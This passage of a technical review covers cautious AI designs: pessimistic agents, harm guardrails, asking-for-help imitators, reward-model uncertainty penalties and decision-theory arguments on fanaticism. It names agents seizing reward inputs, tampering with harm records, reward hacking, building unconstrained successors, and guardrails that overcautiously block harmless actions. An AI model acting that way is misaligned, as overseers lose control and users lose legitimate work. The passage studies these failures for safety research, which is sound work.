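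Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that needs no cutoff, but it is much looser than the bound with one. The cutoff-free bound is the largest product of any theory's credence and the probability of harm that theory predicts, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With the figures above, the divisor is 0.0005. A theory with a credence of one half that predicts a harm probability of only one in 1,000 then raises the bound to 1, which is too high to be informative.

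When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories make the same predictions, the agent's credence in the true theory tends to 1. After enough observations, the agent can safely rely on whichever theory has the largest product of credence and predicted harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations are not independent draws from a fixed distribution if its actions affect what it sees next.

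### Competing accounts of reward and harm

Both groups discuss hypotheses that differ over what counts as good or harmful. Cohen and Hutter imagine operators in Oxford who type the agent's reward on a keyboard. On one model, reward is whatever number someone enters, and on another it is how satisfied the operators are. An agent that averages over the models might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that admits both models assigns the seizure no more value than it has under the second, which is presumably very little. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say such reassurances need more rigour.

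Bengio and colleagues' version has two theories of harm, one about whether harm has occurred and the other about whether the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, evidence cannot change the odds between these theories, and with a small enough α the agent probably admits both. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If the records fail anyway, the agent learns from faulty data, and its credence in the correct theory tends to fall.

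### An imitator that asks

The alpha rule comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the hypotheses are models of how a human demonstrator behaves. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any admitted model gives it. When the models disagree, this leaves some probability over, which the imitator uses to ask the demonstrator. For example, if the demonstrator can only go left or right, and the two admitted models give left probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the imitator goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.3.

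While the true model is in the admitted set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that questions become rare, in the sense that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum. If there are A actions and the true model's prior is p, that sum is at most

A × (24/p + 12) / α³

With two actions, a prior of 0.01 and an α of 0.0005, the bound is about 39 trillion, so the imitator could ask at every step for 39 trillion steps without violating the theorem. A further theorem shows that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. With the same figures and a run of 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below 1 in 10^1,000,000.

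The imitator did far better than this in a toy problem about recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on the cube of α can be improved.

Taking a minimum is essential here for a reason that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They study a common safeguard in which a reward-maximizing agent is penalized for departing from a model of trusted people. If that model averages over hypotheses, it has to allow for many kinds of behaviour in new situations. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then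 predicts that they will pursue reward by any means. Its credence depends on the length of its description, and further observations of normal behaviour do not eliminate it. After the event, the agent can act as this second hypothesis predicts and incur only a limited penalty.

Cohen and Hutter's proof uses a similar copy to restrain the agent, because under the worst-case rule one admitted model is enough to rule out a plan. Under averaging, the copy's share of the credence lets the agent proceed. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the agent for departing from the imitator that takes minimums, with the motto "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They could not test this, because the exact imitator takes too much computation.

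### What the proofs assume

All of these theorems assume that the true hypothesis is on the agent's list with a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show that if a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails, the agent's credence never settles, and it becomes nearly certain of each false theory infinitely many times. Listing every computable world-model makes the assumption easier to accept but makes the calculations infeasible. The bounds also do not cover a smooth continuum of hypotheses, each of which has a prior of zero.

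The proof by Bengio and colleagues assumes that the true theory generates the data, which keeps its credence from falling far. This assumption is harder to interpret for hypotheses about value. Such a hypothesis generates no data unless the agent also has a model connecting value to something observable, such as people's choices or reports of harm. Bengio and colleagues require a process that produces information about harm, but leave its construction to future work. Without such a process, the ratios between the credences of rival value hypotheses never change, so the theorem adds nothing to the prior.

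That prior must also not be too small. If each binary digit of description halves the prior, as before, a true hypothesis that takes 30 digits to describe has a prior of about one in a billion. For a δ of 0.05, α must then be below about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The designer has to choose α without knowing which hypothesis is true, and so without knowing its prior. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge having no general method for estimating it.

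One remedy is to let the mentor or demonstrator act for a while and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. Credence in the true model nearly doubles at each step, at least while it is small, if half the models confidently make a wrong prediction, but it hardly rises if only one does. Even the best training can raise credence in Cohen and Hutter's warning copy only up to a point, because the copy's odds relative to the true model stay fixed until E happens. A β of 0.99 could still exclude the copy after the agent had become almost certain of the true model.

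The agent must also calculate its credences, at least approximately, and then find the admitted hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the admitted set is much harder than approximating the posterior. The hypothesis that determines the agent's decision may have so little credence that random draws from the posterior miss it.

Finally, the guarantees for agents that defer are only as good as the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows the mentor to cause E. If that happens and rewards stay positive, the copy that predicted zero reward is wrong, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing E. A single careless act by the mentor can therefore permanently remove the protection against E.

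### Why overcaution remains a problem

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Their main bound limits how far a guardrail can underestimate harm but not how far it can overestimate harm, so a guardrail that blocked every action would satisfy it. Reducing α makes the agent more likely to keep the true theory, but it also admits more false theories, any one of which can block a harmless action. More data may not help, because some simple theories fit any dataset and still predict harm from safe actions.

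One suggestion is to have a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. A demonstration can refute theories that predict visible harm from the demonstrated action, but not those that predict harm only from something nobody has tried. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor similarly keeps the agent from freezing, but the agent will probably wait for the mentor to be the first to do anything simple and new. The agent loses little by waiting if the mentor is adventurous as well as safe, but it loses a lot if the best available action is one that no mentor would think of.

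Cohen and Hutter still hope that the agent would outperform a human mentor in ordinary matters. They argue that people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given their own observations, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit such patterns. But this argument is about moderate pessimism, and with the β of 0.9999995 in the example above, the agent would need far stronger evidence before relying on a pattern.

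### Newer guarantees

Work since 2025 has kept the mentor but changed how the agent decides when to ask for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to explain why the agent needs outside help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which beforehand, so no learner can guarantee a good result on its own, however it sets its cutoff.

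Their agent has no prior over world-models. It asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has met before, and it assumes that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that both its average shortfall against the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks tend to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee is weaker when it takes more numbers to describe a situation. The bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T^0.75 with one number and about T^0.95 with ten.

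Plaut and colleagues also point out a weakness in earlier performance guarantees, including Cohen and Hutter's. Those guarantees compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has already entered Hell satisfies them, because the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the whole runs of the agent and the mentor from the same starting state.

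Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do without both the admitted set and the minimum. Their agent averages over all its world-models, but it believes that rewards can be as low as −L, although the true ones lie between 0 and 1. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and a great deal to lose. It yields to a mentor whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or less. If it gives a probability of q to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most

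1 − (L + 1) × q

and this is −1 or less whenever q is at least 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough. The size of the imagined loss therefore does much of the work of a cutoff. It also limits fanaticism, since no model can predict anything worse than −L, and if the other models predict rewards near 1, a model with much less than 0.2 per cent of the credence can't trigger a deferral alone.

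Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one leaves no chance of failure and does not depend on the complexity of the true environment. But each additional binary digit needed to describe the event doubles the L required. The expected number of safety deferrals is finite, and its upper limit is proportional to L. If L is 999, the true model's prior is 0.01 and the agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent a step, the limit is about 460,000.

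The agent also consults its mentors at random to learn from them, less often over time, and on all but a shrinking share of steps it does at least about as well as the best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that nobody can compute the exact agent and that it blocks good novelties, such as a superhuman achievement that no mentor could match, along with bad ones. It might also build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

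*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail for a system that makes predictions. People specify the harmful event in natural language, and the system's credences can cover several interpretations of their words. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold amount, compared with staying silent. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is a much larger increase than a rise from 50 to 51 per cent. The designers set the threshold conservatively to allow for estimation errors.

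*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how much error such designs can tolerate. In a simplified version of the Golden Handcuffs setting, suppose a learned predictor's probabilities for any event differ from the ideal ones by at most b, whichever policy the agent follows. To be sure of deferring whenever the ideal agent would, the learned agent must raise its threshold by (L + 1) × b. If L is 999 and b is 0.002, the threshold rises from −1 to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. A larger L protects against more events but requires a more accurate predictor.

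Accuracy is hardest to ensure in rare situations, which may be the ones that matter for safety. Suwandi shows that a situation that arises in one training run in a million can have up to a million times the average prediction error, measured as information lost, without breaking the overall limit. Good deferral decisions also don't guarantee that the learned agent will perform as well as the ideal one. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent gives equal credence to two worlds, one that rewards only the first of two actions and one that rewards only the second. The ideal agent breaks the tie in favour of the first action, while a tiny error leads the learned agent to choose the second. By its own estimates, neither agent has a reason to defer, but in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails.

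## Experiments that vary the degree of caution

The theorems show how small α must be for a given level of assurance, but not how much useful action an agent gives up at that setting. Bengio and colleagues measured this loss in a simulated bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward each time.

### The exploding bandit

Each episode has ten arms, and each arm has a random string of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. A single hidden string of the same length determines the rewards for all the arms. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its string and the hidden string have a 1, and rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible hidden strings and learns something about every arm from each reward.

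If any reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 pulls. The limit is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4. The bandit therefore explodes on nearly half the pulls of an arm that averages 4, compared with about one in 50 for an arm that averages 2. The agent favours arms with high expected reward, so it tends to choose the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to represent goals, such as profit, that conflict with safety.

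The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes per setting. Each guardrail blocks an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a threshold C, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten arms.

| Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| Probability under the true string | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Credence-weighted average over all strings | No deaths at low C, frequent deaths at higher C |
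| Highest probability under any string that passes the alpha rule | Depends strongly on α |
| Probability under the string with the largest product of credence and predicted harm | About as restrictive as the alpha rule with a low α |

No real agent could use the true string, so that guardrail is only a benchmark. The deaths under it at C = 0.1 come from the loose threshold, since 25 pulls with a 10 per cent risk each would end in an explosion about 93 per cent of the time.

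With α near 0, the alpha rule blocked almost every arm, even at the higher thresholds, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the agent's reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early explosions began to lose the agent more reward than the risky arms added. At intermediate values of α, the alpha rule performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with the reverse, so taking the maximum over an admitted set had no consistent advantage.

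The theorem from the previous section helps explain the losses at low α. Each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent assurance requires an α below about 0.00005. But any α below about 0.001 admits all 1,024 strings at the start, including the string of ten ones. Under that string, an arm's average reward equals the number of ones in the arm's string. With C at 0.1, the guardrail allows only arms with at most two ones. No arm qualifies in about 57 per cent of episodes, and in those an agent with 95 per cent assurance stops before its first pull.

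With a large α, the alpha rule can also underestimate the risk of dangerous arms. In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had the agent pull arms at random, with no blocking and no deaths, and measured how often the rule's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative, and therefore uninformative, once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the actual frequency was well above this bound, but the good overall result came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of one half, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

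A likely reason is that an arm is dangerous when its ones match those of the hidden string. An arm that averages 4 has about six ones, and a random string typically matches only three of them, which implies an explosion on about one pull in seven. Until the agent has learned a good deal, relying on one or two leading theories makes the worst arms look ordinary, and a designer who checked only the overall frequency would miss this.

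### An average over the worst cases

An older study comes closer to uncertainty about value, because its hypotheses are reward functions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, drew 2,000 reward functions from an agent's credences and had the agent choose the plan with the highest value of

λ × (average over all samples) + (1 − λ) × (average over the worst samples)

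Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst samples. Brown and colleagues used the worst 1 per cent in one task and the worst 5 per cent in another. They kept these levels fixed and varied λ, the weight on the ordinary average. At λ = 1 the agent follows the expected-value rule, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst samples.

A tail average gives more weight to bad improbable hypotheses, which a cutoff would discard. For the ambitious action in the running example, the worst 1 per cent consists of H4 and about a third of H3's credence, and averages −10,900. H4 has a tenth of the weight in that average, although its credence is only a thousandth. At λ = 0 the agent would wait.

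In the 1 per cent task, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving a machine alone costs little on average but could be very expensive, especially as the machine ages. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before. At intermediate values of λ, it greatly reduced its tail losses by giving up a little expected return.

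The 5 per cent task used a grid of white and red cells. The agent saw one demonstration, which suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. Brown and colleagues scored plans in two ways. When they used a plan's total return, the agent at λ = 0, the most cautious setting, took a shortcut through a red cell, because some sampled reward functions also penalised white cells and a detour crosses more of them. When they subtracted the demonstrator's return, the agent at λ = 0 avoided red entirely. Its behaviour thus depended on the reference point, much as the zero point mattered in *Inverse Reward Design*.

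The number of samples again acts as a cutoff, since 2,000 samples have only about a 2 per cent chance of including a hypothesis with a credence of 1 in 100,000. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to tasks with continuous states and actions.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Designers of language models usually have no explicit list of hypotheses to cut off. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then look for answers it scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the search finds answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors. Recent experiments vary the size of a penalty for answers on which the reward model may be unreliable.

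Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested such a penalty in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks one. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and counted only correct answers as good. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. A large prediction error suggests an answer is unusual, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score.

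The next table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A penalty weight of 0 means only the reward model counts, and a weight of 1 means only familiarity counts. The last column uses a cruder penalty based on a random network's representation.

| Penalty weight | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Random network, N = 512 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
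| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Without the penalty, generating more answers eventually made the selected answer worse. A weight of 0.8 prevented most of that decline, and higher weights slightly reduced accuracy. The quality of the uncertainty estimate mattered as much as the penalty's weight, since no weight on the random network's penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 above 75 per cent. Larger predictors reproduced the representations more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they could reproduce the representations of those answers too.

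The best weight also changed with the task. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems outside mathematics, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7 per cent with the reward model alone, 11.0 per cent with the combination and 22.1 per cent with the penalty alone. The order was the same on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500. When the reward model is badly wrong, it is apparently best to ignore it and choose the most typical answer, so a designer would need to know how wrong the reward model is before choosing the weight.

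However, typical answers are not always right. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th place, probably because the answer was not in the required format. The penalty could also demote a correct answer in an unusual format, or fail to demote a harmful one in a familiar format.

Another approach trains several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging the models' scores and taking the lowest are the two extremes of one formula:

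cautious score = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a model's score, and β (unrelated to the beta rule) controls caution. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 10 and two score it at 0. The cautious score is about 7.6 when β is 20, 5.9 when β is 5 and 1.6 when β is 1. It approaches the average of 8 as β grows and the minimum of 0 as β shrinks. A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average instead, which can give a result lower than any model's score. In this example, it gives about −10 when β is 0.5.

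Hahami and colleagues tested none of this experimentally, and disagreement among reward models is useful only if it correlates with their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation in 2022, partly because they had built all their reward models from the same language model. Models with a shared origin can all make the same mistake, and then their scores won't reveal it, however cautiously the designer combines them.

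More caution at one stage may also do harm at another. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training kept it close to its starting behaviour. They then trained each version further against three reward models. Their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the initial conservatism increased. This is weak evidence, because three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure's values are also strange, because it counts only moments when the reward model's score had risen more than true accuracy, yet the gap between them was mostly negative and at one point reached about −3 million. The paper proposes that the effect arises because conservative training narrows the range of the model's answers, but the outputs of the three versions were almost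 equally varied.

### Adjusting the penalty to measured harm

Instead of fixing a penalty in advance, a designer can choose an acceptable rate of harm and let the penalty adjust. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give each action the score

usefulness − λ × (total difference between the overseers' ratings of this action and of a safe default)

Overseers are weaker models that rate actions for qualities such as honesty and fairness. After each step, the system raises λ if it observed harm and lowers λ otherwise. With a step size of 0.1 and a target harm rate of 5 per cent, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean steps reverse the increase from one violation.

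Overman and Bayati tried this on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, rated how useful each action was, and five overseers built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how ethical it was. They ran each setting ten times, for 100 steps per run. A violation counted only if a less harmful action was available, and the safe default was the available action with the fewest violations.

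| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, but the effect of caution on reward differed greatly between the games. The 15 per cent target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations, so any kind of harm it missed would affect neither λ nor the results.

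Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed penalty in a simulated landscape where an agent harms animals by entering their cells. Animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The next table shows one 70-step run for each combination.

| Season and method | Harm | Longest wait, in steps | Cells visited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer, fixed penalty | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer, adjusted penalty | 61 | 14 | 24 |
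| Winter, fixed penalty | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter, adjusted penalty | 55 | 12 | 36 |

The adjusted penalty did better in summer on both harm and waiting. In winter, it let the agent explore more but caused almost three times as much harm. Overman and Bayati consider this the right tradeoff because each cell held fewer animals. Over the two seasons, the adjusted penalty caused slightly more harm in total (116 against 107), so whether it did better overall depends on how much the extra exploration was worth.

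In this experiment, the method also responds to how often harm occurs but not to how severe it is, since entering a cell with one animal raises λ as much as entering a cell with ten. Because λ falls after every clean step, an agent with a target above zero gradually becomes less cautious until it does harm again. The proven bound also allows extra violations early on. If λ starts at 0 and the agent becomes safe only when λ reaches 0.8, a step size of 0.1 allows up to nine violations on top of the target rate. This may be acceptable for lies in a game, but not for a harm that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for them.

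### Dangers that never appear in training

None of these experiments tests a danger that is rare, severe and absent from the system's observations. Explosions, wrong answers and violations were all common enough to count, so the researchers could trace how usefulness changes with caution. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000. If it did appear, it would hardly change an average that counts every failure equally.

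A penalty for unfamiliarity could in principle stop an agent from causing a harm nobody has listed, but it also discourages harmless novelty. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) shows how severe this conflict can be for an agent that may act or abstain when losses have no limit. A single careless trial can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very different from what the agent has seen, it cannot explore safely, and its best policy is to abstain every time.

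Researchers could plant a rare danger in a test. In the bandit, for example, pulling one arm could do enormous harm in 3 per cent of episodes, with no earlier sign of it. If the agent had an explicit list of hypotheses and a correct prior, researchers could calculate the outcome without running the test, as they can for H3 under the worst-case rule. A floor of 0.01 would prevent the harm, but a floor of 0.05 would not. The test would not help anyone choose between those floors, because the researchers would have chosen the probability and size of the harm themselves. Researchers would learn more by running the test on a learned system, because nobody can calculate in advance whether its estimate of uncertainty will rise before the harm occurs.

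## Whether any rule can avoid both failures

A designer who finds no reason to prefer a floor of 0.01 to one of 0.05 might look for a better kind of rule, one that gives weight to improbable warnings but never lets a single extreme warning determine the decision. Beckstead and Thomas prove that no consistent rule does both in every case. Their proof concerns improbable outcomes rather than improbable accounts of value, so it needs some adapting to apply here.

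### The devil's trades

You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. Each trade looked like a clear improvement, but together they replaced a guaranteed year of life with almost no chance of living any longer.

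Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes implies that no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. More exactly, however strictly we define "slight", there is a payoff x and a pair of probabilities p and q, with q slightly below p, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q. A theory is reckless if, for every payoff x and every probability p above zero, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for certain. It is non-transitive if it ranks some A above B and B above C, but doesn't rank A above C.

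Every theory has at least one of these properties. If a theory is not timid, then on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. We can therefore start with x for certain and lower the probability in slight steps, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new prospect better than the last. If each step lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent, about 13,800 steps bring it down to one in a million. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than x for certain. Since x and the final probability could have been anything, the theory is reckless.

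Beckstead and Thomas require any definition of "slight" to leave some margin on both sides of every probability. Slight steps can therefore cross a threshold, because one step reaches it from just above and another passes it. Without this requirement, the steps might shrink as they approach the threshold and never cross it.

### The same chain with harms

The argument also works for losses. A negatively reckless agent would accept a large, certain loss to avoid an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently larger one. A negatively timid agent sometimes chooses the risk of a much larger loss over that of a smaller one because the larger loss is slightly less probable.

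To apply this to a cutoff, suppose an agent considers H1, H2 and one warning hypothesis, which comes in a series of versions. Version 0 is H3. Each later version is ten times as grave as the one before and 0.1 per cent less credible, and the lost credence goes to H1. The modest action scores 40 on every version.

| Version | Credence | Ambitious action's score | Worst-case rule, floor 0.01 | Expected value, no cutoff |
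|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | −1,000 | Modest | Ambitious |
| 1 | 2.897% | −10,000 | Modest | Modest |
| 1,064 | 1.0002% | −10^1,067 | Modest | Modest |
| 1,065 | 0.9992% | −10^1,068 | Ambitious | Modest |
| 30,000 | 1 in 370 trillion | −10^30,003 | Ambitious | Modest |

Under the floor, version 1,064 counts in full and a nearly identical version counts for nothing, although the second is ten times graver. A different floor would only move the break to another pair. The expected-value rule without a cutoff has no such break, but it still requires heeding the warning at one chance in 370 trillion, and it would require giving up far more than the ambitious action if the alternatives were worse.

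With a fixed admitted set, the worst-case rule ranks actions by a single number, W(a), so its ranking is transitive. The ranking is also transitive along the series, where the floor is fixed and the set changes, because the rule still assigns each prospect one number. The rule must therefore be timid or reckless.

For harms, the worst-case rule without a cutoff is extremely reckless, because a loss of 1,001 on any hypothesis with positive credence counts as worse than a certain loss of 1,000. Adding a cutoff makes the rule timid at the cutoff and leaves it just as extreme above it. For gains, the rule is timid with or without a cutoff, because it gives no weight to a prize that is absent under even one admitted hypothesis.

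### Discounting small probabilities

Some philosophers have tried to avoid recklessness by ignoring small probabilities on principle. Monton requires this, as Kosonen explains, but Nicholas J. J. Smith (not the Smith who based a threshold on abnormality) only permits it. Smith also allows the threshold to be set below every relevant probability when there are finitely many possible outcomes, so his view may change nothing in ordinary cases.

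The simplest version, which drops every outcome below the threshold, has the counting problem described earlier. Tail discounting avoids that problem and works much like the trimmed mean. The agent sets aside a fixed probability ε at each end of a prospect's range of outcomes, averages the rest, and uses what it set aside only to break ties.

Applied to the running example with ε at 0.01, the bottom tail takes all of H4's credence and 0.009 of H3's, and the top tail takes 0.01 of H1's. The ambitious action then averages

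(0.02 × −1,000 + 0.37 × 80 + 0.59 × 100) / 0.98 = 70

against about 55.8 for the modest action, so the agent takes the ambitious one. H4 has no influence, but H3 keeps about two-thirds of its weight. If the loss on H3 were above about 1,700 points, the agent would switch to the modest action. That is a more graduated response than a floor gives, since a floor of 0.01 would forbid the ambitious action even if the loss on H3 were tiny.

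The chain still breaks at the same place, however. A small part of the credence in version 1,064 lies outside the tail, and with 10^1,067 at stake, that part is enough to decide the choice. Version 1,065 lies entirely inside the tail, so it is ignored. Beckstead and Thomas call the positive form of this threshold "timidity", where creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. They find the negative form untenable. Tail discounting also permits long shots that are almost as strange as the ones it blocks. With ε at 0.00001 and no limit on value, any certain payoff is still worse than a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one.

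Timidity is hard to confine to rare cases like these. In another of their examples, a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Engineers redesign the mechanism to save 10,000, but with a 1 per cent chance of a fault, in which case it saves 999. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 if the fault occurs. Each change looks excellent. After 1,000 of them, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives, or none if the fault occurs, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. A timid theory may imply that the final design is no better than the original, and so that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

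### Small differences in probability

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that discounting the tails does not even deal with the cases that made people worry about fanaticism. A voter's candidate already has some middling chance of winning, and one vote raises it very slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction similarly change a risk that is neither zero nor one. If someone can lower a risk from 0.5 to slightly below 0.5, nothing relevant lies in the tails, and tail discounting recommends the same sacrifices as ordinary expected value. Bounded utilities have a similar gap.

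A thorough opponent of fanaticism therefore needs a stronger principle, which Tarsney calls General Anti-Fanaticism. Under this principle, there is some improvement (such as one more year of happy life) and some probability p for which making the improvement whichever outcome occurs is better than moving a probability of p or less from a worse outcome to a better one. This holds whatever the two outcomes are and however probable they already were.

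His theorem shows that the principle conflicts with three others: that every outcome could be at least a little better, that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, and that preferences do not form a cycle. The next table shows the proof for four equally probable states and a p of one quarter.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
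| P0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down the table adds a point in three states and takes away four points in the remaining one. Under General Anti-Fanaticism, the agent prefers each prospect to the one before it, because the loss has a probability of only one quarter. But P4 gives 4 for certain and P0 gives 5 for certain, so the agent also prefers P0 to P4, which makes its preferences cyclic. If p is one in a million, the same argument works with a million states. A parallel version covers losses, with "every outcome could be worse" as the first principle.

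Tarsney connects this with a dilemma that Cibinel published in 2023, in which discounters can avoid fanaticism only by accepting circular preferences. Tail discounting avoids circular preferences but remains fanatical about middling probabilities. Tarsney also constructs a rule that accepts circular preferences to avoid fanaticism. It compares two prospects by lining up their results from worst to best, and ignores any advantage that covers too narrow a band of probability. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, no circle has fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, which makes the agent hard to exploit in practice, but Tarsney still considers the circles a serious drawback.

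He suggests dropping the assumption that an agent must either prefer one of any two prospects or be exactly indifferent between them. Without that assumption, an agent could start with no view on how most of the prospects in the table compare and treat each choice as settling a preference. It could trade from P0 to P3, but it would then refuse P4, because its choices would have committed it to ranking P3 at least as high as P0. This agent still counts as timid on Beckstead and Thomas's definition, which requires only that the safer prospect be "no worse". But unlike an agent with a firm cutoff, it can accept the better payoff.

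### Paying for what one already has

Decision theorists often test preferences with money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) investigates those in which the agent knows in advance which choices it will face. Kosonen builds several money pumps for agents that discount small probabilities, and the one about harms is most relevant to cutoffs.

Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent. It holds a prospect with a 98 per cent chance of a slightly good result and a 2 per cent chance of turning into a gamble. The gamble has a 49 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise gives a slightly good result. If the gamble comes up, someone will offer to swap it for a result of exactly zero, and the agent would accept to avoid the 49 per cent chance of disaster. At the outset, however, the overall chance of disaster is 0.98 per cent. The agent ignores this chance,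 so it sees the later swap only as a loss of the slightly good result. It therefore pays a small fee to prevent the offer, although it could have kept the same prospect for nothing by refusing to pay and then declining the swap.

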